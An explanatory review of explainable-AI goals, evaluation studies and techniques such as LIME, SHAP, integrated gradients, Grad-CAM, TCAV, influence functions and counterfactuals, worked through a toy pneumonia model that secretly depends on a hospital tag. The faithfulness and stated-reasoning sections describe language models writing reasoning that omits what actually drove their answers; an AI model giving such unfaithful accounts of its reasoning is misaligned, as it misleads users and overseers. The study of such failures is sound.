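# Which AI explanation techniques help find bias, support clinical decisions and build trust

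## Three goals for explanations and how to test each

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produces its outputs. The models that perform best on images and text are mostly neural networks with millions of parameters or more, and nobody can follow such a computation by reading it. Some researchers therefore build interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Others leave the trained model as it is and compute a post hoc explanation, such as a heatmap that colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, includes the audience in its definition of explainability, because a detail that makes a model clear to a programmer may mean nothing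 to a patient.

X-rays often carry a small tag that identifies the hospital. If one hospital in the training data treats sicker patients than the others, the tag predicts pneumonia, and a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays can score well by relying on it. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays to test how well pneumonia classifiers carried over between three hospital systems. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, classifiers for COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. A drop of that size suggests that the model relies on something peculiar to its training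 hospitals, but doesn't show what it is.

An engineer, a doctor and a hospital's managers might each want an explanation of the pneumonia classifier for a different reason. The engineer has to find out before release whether it relies on the tag. The doctor has one prediction for one patient and must decide on treatment. The managers must decide how far their staff should trust the system. A heatmap that highlights the tag would show the engineer what she was looking for. It would help the doctor less, because she would learn that the prediction is suspect but not whether the patient has pneumonia. A display that made every doctor more confident in the classifier could leave the hospital worse off if that confidence isn't warranted.

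An explanation goal is the job an explanation is meant to do. Each of the three people has a different goal: finding bias, supporting a decision or building deserved trust. Bias here means a systematic effect on a model's outputs from a factor that should not matter, such as a hospital tag or a patient's race.

Early surveys listed more goals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues counted nine, including fairness, interactivity and privacy awareness, and noted that almost none of the papers they reviewed fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) sorted eight goals by type of user, from novices to AI experts, and paired them with ways to measure success. Few researchers have taken such measurements. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability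 with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability or interpretability, of which 128 (0.7%) included any kind of study with people. A keyword search will have missed some, and not every question about an explanation needs human participants, but the number is still very small for a field whose products are supposed to help people.

### Telling a flawed model from a sound one

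An engineer who sees a suspicious heatmap cannot tell whether it is right, because she does not know what the model relies on. To test whether an explanation technique can find bias, researchers need models in which they planted flaws themselves, and sound models for comparison.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such pairs. In one case they took X-rays of hands, which doctors use to estimate a child's bone age, and pasted a hospital tag onto every image from the youngest, pre-puberty group before training. In other cases they added a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then used a "spurious score" to check that the model had learned to rely on the added signal. For the tag, they took untagged images that the model assigned to other classes, added the tag, and recorded how often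 the prediction switched to the class that had the tag in training. They classed models that scored above 0.85 as spurious and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and every added signal as normal.

Adebayo and colleagues used both kinds of model to measure explanations in three situations. In the first, the engineer already suspects the tag and can look at tagged images. A good explanation of the spurious model then highlights only the tag. In the second, she suspects nothing and may have only clean images, so the spurious model's explanations must differ visibly from the normal model's to warn her. The third measure covers false alarms. If the normal model's explanation of a tagged image looks like the spurious model's, she may reject a sound classifier. Without this measure, a technique that highlighted the tag on every image for every model would get a perfect score.

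People may miss a difference that a metric detects, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals, and they included a control condition with predictions but no explanations. The unwarned group is more informative because someone who already suspects the tag can run a simpler check, similar to the spurious score, by pasting the tag onto clean images and watching the predictions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different metric for the same unwarned situation, which puts heatmaps and other types of explanation on a common scale.

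### Comparing with advice alone

For the doctor, what counts is whether she decides better with the prediction and the explanation than with the prediction by itself. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write this as a subtraction:

behavioural value of an explanation = B − B₀

B is the average score of people who see the case, the prediction and the explanation, and B₀ is the average for people who see only the case and the prediction. The result can be negative. The score may be accuracy, or may account for the consequences of each decision. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores something in between.

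Comparing people who get an AI's prediction and explanation with people who get no AI help credits the explanation with any effect of the prediction itself. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) split 300 people into three conditions: no AI, a prediction, or a prediction with a short rule that explained it. Half of the participants judged from census data whether a person had a high income, and half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. On the income task, people with the prediction and explanation were more accurate than people without AI (p < 0.001), which on its own would have suggested that explanations help. But people with only the prediction were also more accurate than the unaided group, and the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). On the reoffending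 task, no group differed significantly from any other.

The experiment had 50 people for each task and condition, so it could have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign of a large one. Of the 200 people who received predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI that advised them, and four of those 14 also received explanations.

Guo and colleagues add a theoretical reason for caution. They treat an explanation as computed from the input and the prediction, so it cannot add any information about the patient to what those two already contain. They prove that an ideal reasoner who knew how X-rays, predictions and diseases are related would gain nothing from it. An explanation may still draw a real doctor's attention to a shadow she had overlooked. Any benefit has to come from making up for human limits like this, so testing for a benefit is hard without studying people.

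### Four outcomes when person and advice differ

An explanation can raise people's average accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 75% of two-way decisions and people follow it 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They will be correct in 55% of cases (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40). If an explanation makes them follow it 70% of the time, again whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 60%.

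Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, and some saw written explanations. Both additions made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct.

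The usual target is appropriate reliance. A common definition, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by asking people for a judgement before they see any advice and a final decision afterwards. When the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible.

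| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used this scheme in a study where 46 people told the common cold, influenza and dengue fever apart from lists of symptoms. One of their two AI models had learned from data with too many dengue cases. A participant who rightly says "influenza", hears "dengue" from that model and switches has over-relied. If the participant and the model both say "dengue" from the start, the case drops out of the count, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or simply held the same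 opinion.

Two ratios summarise the outcomes:

relative AI reliance = correct reliance on AI ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100% for a person who always accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues measured them in 199 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with advice from a classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the classifier raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The highlighting seems to have helped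 people accept correct advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice, although the evidence for the gain is borderline.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the ratios above, and ten used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final decision. Under the older scheme, a person who was wrong from the start, received wrong advice and stayed wrong also counts as over-relying, so overreliance rates from two studies may not be comparable. A drawback of the newer scheme is that people must make an initial decision before they see the advice, which doctors don't do when their screen shows the X-ray and the prediction together.

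### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

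Trust scores and behaviour also diverged in the hotel review experiment. People who saw highlighted words followed good advice more often, yet their average trust score was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45 for people who saw none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did find a correlation of 0.425 between trust scores and the tendency to follow AI advice, but that leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People in that study who checked the underlying evidence, a sensible precaution when a system's quality is unknown, tended to trust the system slightly less. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

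A high trust score is therefore not a success in itself. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) draws on the older idea of calibration, which holds that trust should match how trustworthy the system is. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) turns this idea into an experiment. Researchers measure people's trust, change how good the model actually is, for instance by handicapping it, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

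The hospital could run this experiment on its pneumonia classifier by measuring doctors' trust in a sound version and in a version that relies on the tag, with and without explanations. The explanations build deserved trust if they widen the gap in trust between the two versions. If they raise trust in both by the same amount, they have failed, even if doctors like them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

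Suppose the classifier relies on the hospital tag and a heatmap highlights a cloudy patch in the left lung. A doctor would find the heatmap convincing, but it would be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output. The engineer needs a faithful heatmap, which would highlight the tag, even though it would look absurd.

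The same work describes how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and it learns to produce similar ones, which may have nothing to do with the model's computation. If a judge reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning, the outcome may be worse than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because users want to understand how a decision was made, not to be persuaded that it is correct. The problem also arises with today's language models, which often write out step-by-step reasoning with their answers. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), this reasoning can read like a logical derivation and still omit factors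 that affected the answer.

Finding bias requires faithfulness, but improving decisions depends on it less. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which some participants saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Those heatmaps could not be faithful, yet they raised participants' accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Genuine heatmaps raised it by 10 points (7 to 13). The participants had been poor at spotting fake reviews without help, so they had a lot of room to improve. Even so, an engineer who chose a heatmap technique because it had made people more accurate would have no grounds to believe what it showed about the tag.

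## How the main techniques produce an explanation

Suppose a hospital estimates the risk that a patient has pneumonia with a model so small that anyone can check an explanation of it by hand. The model has two inputs. F is 1 if the patient has a fever, and T is 1 if the X-ray carries a particular hospital's tag; otherwise each is 0. The formula is

risk = 0.1 + 0.2F + 0.1T + 0.4FT

and an alarm goes off when the risk reaches 0.5. The last term adds 0.4 only when fever and tag occur together, which leaves four possible outputs:

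| | No tag | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fever | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The tag has no medical meaning, yet no patient can set off the alarm without it. An engineer would want to know that. She could see it in this formula, but with a neural network she would have to rely on the output of an explanation technique. Two patients with a fever are enough to compare the techniques. The tagged patient has a risk of 0.8 and sets off the alarm, while the untagged patient has a risk of 0.3 and doesn't.

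### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only one case and the ability to run the model on altered copies of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME switches off random subsets of these parts, for instance by greying out patches, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the output from which parts were on. The best g is the one that minimises

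Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and the squared term measures how far g's output is from it. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts g may use. The output is the list of coefficients in g, which identifies the parts a simple formula needs to imitate the model near this case.

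The tagged patient has only four possible copies, with risks of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If each part switched off halves a copy's weight, the best fit gives fever a coefficient of 0.47 and the tag 0.37. If all copies count equally, the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.30. If the weights fall so steeply that only the smallest changes matter, the coefficients approach 0.60 and 0.50. The pneumonia model doesn't determine which of these is right, because the user or the software chooses σ.

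A weighted sum also can't reproduce the 0.4FT term, so none of the fits is exact. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is very non-linear even close to the case, it may have no faithful explanation of this kind, and they suggest telling the user how well g fits. The choice of parts also limits what the method can detect. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no patch is responsible for the tint, so switching patches off will not reveal the tint's effect.

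When an input has hundreds of parts, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, so a second run may give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook.

For the untagged patient, LIME has a bigger problem than noise. In its original form, it only switches off parts of the input that are present, so it would not test the model with a tag added and would give the tag no weight.

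### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a team earns among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. When the method is applied to a model, the features take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added, across every order in which the features could be added.

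For the tagged patient, start from a baseline with neither fever nor tag, where the risk is 0.1. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Fever adds | Tag adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then tag | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tag first, then fever | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Fever and tag share the 0.4 that they produce only together. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

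φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ combinations, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible above about 20 features. Software therefore samples combinations, or uses shortcuts that exist for particular kinds of model such as decision trees.

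Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its usual name, SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values under different weights, which force g to match the model exactly when all parts are on and when all are off. In the example, g must then equal 0.8 for the tagged patient and 0.1 at the baseline, and the best fit is again 0.4 and 0.3.

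The untagged patient's Shapley values are 0.2 for fever and 0 for the tag. An engineer who saw only this explanation would not learn that the model uses tags. The tag correctly gets 0 because the patient's tag value is the same as the baseline's, so adding it does not change the model's output.

The proof of uniqueness doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent, and most models can't run with a missing input. The simplest solution is to fill in the baseline's value, but the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that records a person's sex as 0 or 1. With an all-zeros baseline, a man's sex gets a value of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Similarly, if the hospital's database in the pneumonia example recorded "no tag" as 1 and "tag" as 0, an all-zeros baseline would be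 a tagged patient without a fever. The tagged patient's fever would then get 0.6 and the tag would get 0.

Instead of using a single baseline, many tools average over comparisons with real patients. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have neither fever nor tag, and half have both. Compared with the first half, the untagged patient gets 0.2 for fever and 0 for the tag. Compared with the second half, the patient gets 0 for fever and −0.5 for the tag. The averages are 0.1 for fever and −0.25 for the tag, so the tag's absence lowers this patient's predicted risk. The engineer can see this effect only if the comparison group includes tagged patients.

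These calculations mix feature values that may never occur together, such as a fever without a tag in this imaginary hospital. A "conditional" version avoids that by filling in only values that fit what is already known about the patient. However, correlated features then share credit even if the model ignores one of them. For example, a repaired model, risk = 0.1 + 0.5F, doesn't use the tag. In the same hospital, the conditional Shapley values for a patient with both a fever and a tag would still be 0.125 each, because knowing about either one reveals the other.

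Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this effect in a simple model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features received credit despite having no role in the formula. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature its developers had left out. Chen and colleagues think the conditional version can be useful because shared credit may show that a model depends on a protected characteristic through a correlated feature. To find out which features the formula itself uses, they recommend averaging over real cases without conditioning.

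### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. A neural network can compute the gradients for all pixels of an image in a single backward pass, which makes this the cheapest kind of heatmap. For the pneumonia model, imagine F and T as dials that can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradients are

fever: 0.2 + 0.4T
tag: 0.1 + 0.4F

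The tagged patient gets 0.6 for fever and 0.5 for the tag. The untagged patient gets 0.2 and 0.5, so the gradient shows the tag's influence even in a patient who doesn't have one, because it measures the effect of a small increase in an input rather than the contribution of its present value. This warning is easily lost, though. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives the untagged patient 0.5 × 0 = 0 for the tag. On a real X-ray, the tag consists of many pixels, and brightening one of them slightly doesn't create a tag.

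Gradients can also miss a feature that is present and decisive. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is responsible for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has travelled:

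IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and the integral averages the gradient for feature i along that path. In practice, 20 to 300 points are enough. For the tagged patient, fever and the tag move from baseline to case together. Fever's gradient rises from 0.2 to 0.6, with an average of 0.4, and the tag's rises from 0.1 to 0.5, with an average of 0.3. As with Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline.

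The two techniques agree here only because the formula is so simple. They disagree on a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, when the baseline is 0 and 0 and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, which limits the output, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

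Both techniques depend on the baseline. If the comparison is with a patient who has a fever but no tag, the tagged patient's fever gets 0 and the tag gets 0.5. These scores explain why this patient's risk is higher than that of other people with a fever, not why it is higher than a healthy person's. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two numbers and conclude that each answer is valid for its own baseline. For images, the usual baseline is entirely black, so black pixels always get zero. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so this baseline undercounts anything a model infers from the dark areas of the lungs.

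### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a technique of the same name for these networks. The technique uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where detectors respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects, and the maps still show roughly where those structures are.

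The technique first works out how much each feature map matters for the class in question, by averaging the gradient of the class score y over all Z cells of the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of map k in row i and column j. Grad-CAM then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

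The result shows which parts of the image the network uses as evidence for the class. It is coarse because it has only as many cells as the feature maps, which are 14 by 14 in Selvaraju and colleagues' example networks. Software stretches this grid over the original image, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs.

Suppose the pneumonia model uses a network with one detector to detect the tag in the X-ray. The detector's map has a 1 in the tag's cell and 0 everywhere else. T is the sum of the map's cells, and fever comes from the patient's chart. When the patient has a fever, increasing any cell raises the risk at a rate of 0.5, so the map's weight is 0.5. The tagged patient's heatmap has one bright cell, on the tag. Fever doesn't appear because it has no pixels. For the untagged patient, the weight is still 0.5, but the heatmap is blank because every cell of the map is 0.

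The ReLU step can hide a spurious correlation. If a tag in the image comes from a hospital with unusually healthy patients, a model may learn to predict a lower risk of pneumonia when the tag is present. The tag would then leave no mark on the heatmap for pneumonia, and the engineer would have to compute a heatmap for "no pneumonia" to find it. The averaging step discards the differences between cells. According to Sarpong and Commey, the heatmap may therefore not reflect the prediction faithfully, and a variant called HiResCAM omits the averaging for this reason.

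### Concept activation

A heatmap can highlight the lower left lung without showing whether the model responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of a rib or the grain of the film. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) distinguishes between where in an image a model responds and what it responds to there. Concept activation techniques start with what the model might be responding to: a person chooses a concept, and the technique tests how far the model's output depends on it.

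The best-known version is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects images that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images. TCAV runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that one layer computes for each image. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the side with the concept images.

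TCAV next measures how the class score would change if a case's activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the activations of case x and h for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a class score. The final result covers a whole class:

TCAV score = number of cases in the class with S(x) > 0 ÷ number of cases in the class

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

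If a layer of the pneumonia model held just the values F and T, the vector for the tag would point along T, and S(x) would be 0.1 + 0.4F. This is positive for every patient, so the TCAV score is 1. Untagged patients contribute to the score as much as tagged ones, so the engineer doesn't need to find the right patient, but she must think of testing for the tag. CRAFT, a technique presented in Fel's thesis, extracts concepts automatically, and sparse autoencoders have a similar purpose in language models, but a person must still work out what each extracted concept means.

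A TCAV score of 1 also doesn't measure how much the tag raises the risk. It counts only the sign of S(x), so a tag that raised the risk by 0.001 would score the same as this one. If all the tagged examples came from feverish patients and the random ones didn't, the vector would point partly towards fever, and the engineer might attribute fever's effect to the tag. She could avoid this by pasting the tag onto half of a set of otherwise similar X-rays.

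### Influence functions

A model relies on a hospital tag because of the data it learned from, and influence functions try to trace an output back to that data. They take one case, the trained model and its training set, and rank the training examples by their estimated effect on the output. The obvious way to measure that effect is to delete an example, train the model again and compare. With a large network and a million examples, nobody can afford this, so influence functions estimate the result from the model as it stands:

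change in output if example z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

All gradients here are with respect to the model's parameters, not its inputs. L is the error that training is designed to minimise, and ∇L(z) describes how the error on training example z changes with the parameters. ∇f(x) describes how the output for case x changes with the parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the average training error and is used to convert ∇L(z) into the shift in the parameters that z caused. The number of training examples is n. For a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so software has to approximate it.

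Suppose the pneumonia model learned its four risks as averages, and that ten training patients had both a fever and the tag, eight of them with pneumonia. Removing one of the eight would lower the tagged patient's risk from 0.8 to 7/9, or about 0.78. Removing one of the two healthy patients would raise it to 8/9, or about 0.89. The influence formula estimates these changes as −0.02 and +0.08, close to the true values of −0.022 and +0.089. The two healthy patients rank highest because removing either one would change the risk most.

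An attentive engineer might notice that all ten patients in this ranking have tagged X-rays. The untagged patient's ranking would contain only untagged patients, because only they affected that average. The separation is less strict in a neural network, because every training example affects the same parameters.

### Counterfactual explanations and anchors

A counterfactual explanation starts from the output and searches for the smallest change to the input that would alter it. To cancel an alarm, the search is for a new input x′ that minimises

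distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0.5

For the tagged patient, removing only the tag lowers the risk to 0.3 and cancels the alarm. Removing only the fever lowers the risk to 0.2 and also cancels it. Because both are single changes, the technique must either show both or use a further rule to choose between them. Shapley values rank fever above the tag, 0.4 to 0.3, but the ranking doesn't show that the alarm requires both.

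The untagged patient has no alarm to cancel, so we instead search for the smallest change that would trigger one, which is adding a tag. The counterfactual therefore exposes the flaw in the same case where the Shapley value was zero.

A counterfactual describes the model, not the patient. For example, paracetamol would lower the fever and cancel the alarm without treating the pneumonia. In images, the smallest change may be a scatter of pixels too faint for a person to see, so it explains nothing to them. Some techniques therefore remove a region and use a generative model to fill the gap with realistic content. Sarpong and Commey describe one called FIDO-CA.

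Anchors turn the search around and look for conditions that keep the output the same. An anchor is a short rule that the case satisfies, such that

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule) ≥ 1 − δ

for altered inputs z and a small tolerance δ. The tagged patient's alarm has the anchor "fever and tag". For the untagged patient, "no tag" is enough by itself, because no untagged patient ever sets off the alarm.

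### Different answers about the same tag

Each of these techniques correctly describes the same formula in its own terms, but an engineer who used only one could get a very different impression of the tag depending on which one they chose.

| Technique | Question about the tag | Tagged patient | Untagged patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | What weight does a simple imitation of the model give it near this case? | 0.37 (if each part switched off halves the weight) | None |
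| Shapley values, zero baseline | What is its share of the rise above the baseline? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gradient | How fast would the risk rise with a little more of it? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | What does it add on the way from the baseline? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | Is there evidence for pneumonia where it appears? | Bright cell | Blank |
| TCAV | In what share of the class does it push the score up? | 1 (whole class) | 1 (whole class) |
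| Influence functions | Which training patients shaped this output? | Tagged ones | Untagged ones |
| Counterfactual | Does the smallest change that flips the alarm involve it? | Yes, or fever | Yes |

A Shapley value of 0 is correct for the untagged patient's risk, but it misleads an engineer who takes it to describe the model as a whole. The same reasoning supports the advice from Adebayo and colleagues to compute heatmaps or influence rankings on inputs that contain the suspected spurious signal. Both this check and TCAV require the user to already have a particular signal in mind.

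The gradient and the counterfactual look better in the table because this model receives the tag as a single named input. An X-ray classifier receives pixels, and there is no particular reason to expect a search for small pixel changes to find a hospital tag.

### Models that people can follow

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and the pneumonia formula is an example. It shows the tag's role for every patient at once, including those without a tag. The same model also fits into a list of rules:

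- If fever and tag, the risk is 0.8.
- Otherwise, if fever, the risk is 0.3.
- Otherwise, if tag, the risk is 0.2.
- Otherwise, the risk is 0.1.

To get a model this short, training has to penalise length as well as error:

minimise average error + λ × number of terms or rules

A larger λ produces a shorter but possibly less accurate model. A simple form isn't enough without this sparsity because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can take in a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of features, even if every weight is open to inspection. Short formulas can also mislead hasty readers. For example, the coefficient of T is 0.1, but the tag adds 0.5 for someone with a fever. When features are strongly correlated, as Chen and colleagues note, different sets of coefficients can be equally accurate, so a small coefficient doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant.

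Rules and formulas work well for charts and laboratory values, where each input already means something. A rule about pixel 40,312 would help nobody. Concept bottleneck models deal with this in two stages:

concepts = g(x), then output = h(concepts)

In a concept bottleneck model, the first stage, usually a neural network, estimates concepts that people have chosen and labelled in the training data, such as "cloudy patch" or "enlarged heart". The second stage, which can be a short formula, computes the output from those estimates alone. The explanation consists of the concept values and how much each contributes to the output. TCAV, by contrast, tests whether an already trained network is sensitive to a concept, and doesn't require the network to compute its output from concepts.

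If the hospital's model used fever and the tag as concepts, a doctor could set the tag to 0 and see the predicted risk fall from 0.8 to 0.3. A sensible developer would leave the tag out of the concepts. This removes it from the second stage, but the first-stage network might learn to report a cloudier patch whenever the tag is present. The tag would then still raise the predicted risk, even though the formula would look medically sound.

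Prototype models keep a set of typical training examples and compute the output from the case's similarity to each of them:

score = Σ wⱼ × similarity(x, pⱼ)

where pⱼ is a prototype and wⱼ its weight. They answer the question of which known cases this one resembles. The pneumonia model fits this form as well, with one prototype for each of the four kinds of patient, a similarity of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the four risks as weights. For the tagged patient, the doctor would see the X-ray of an earlier patient with a fever and a tag, and a weight of 0.8. The comparison is an accurate account of the computation, but two chest X-rays resemble each other in many ways, and the picture doesn't show her that the tag was what counted. Some tools attach similar examples to an ordinary network after training. Those are post hoc explanations, and the network may not have used the similarity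 at all.

The main practical drawback of interpretable models is that they have to replace the existing model. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason for using post hoc techniques, because an organisation with a network that already performs well may not want to start again.

### Stated reasoning

Language models can write explanations themselves, without any additional technique. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way to obtain such text, called chain-of-thought prompting. The user includes a few solved problems with detailed explanations in the prompt, and the model then writes out steps for the new problem, often reaching a better answer.

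The model generates this text in the same way as any other, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each drawn from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. When the reasoning comes first, the probability of a response is

P(reasoning, answer | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

A model's answer can depend on the reasoning it writes before answering. But the answer also depends directly on the question, so the reasoning can leave out parts of the question that affected the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it.

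Better answers alone don't establish Mucsányi and colleagues' claim that a model prompted in this way learns to rely on the right cues. A language model that reads patients' records could happen to assign exactly the risks in the pneumonia formula. For the tagged patient, it might put the risk at 0.8 and write that a high temperature is a common sign of pneumonia. That sentence is true and sounds like a reason, but the model would have put the risk at only 0.3 for fever without the tag.

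Every other technique described here computes something from the model's parameters, its internal activations or its outputs for altered inputs. Stated reasoning is itself an output, so the engineer has to test it as she would any other output. She could delete the tag from the record and ask the model again. If the predicted risk falls to 0.3 but the written reasons stay the same, those reasons left out the tag's effect on the prediction.

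## Finding spurious correlations in image models

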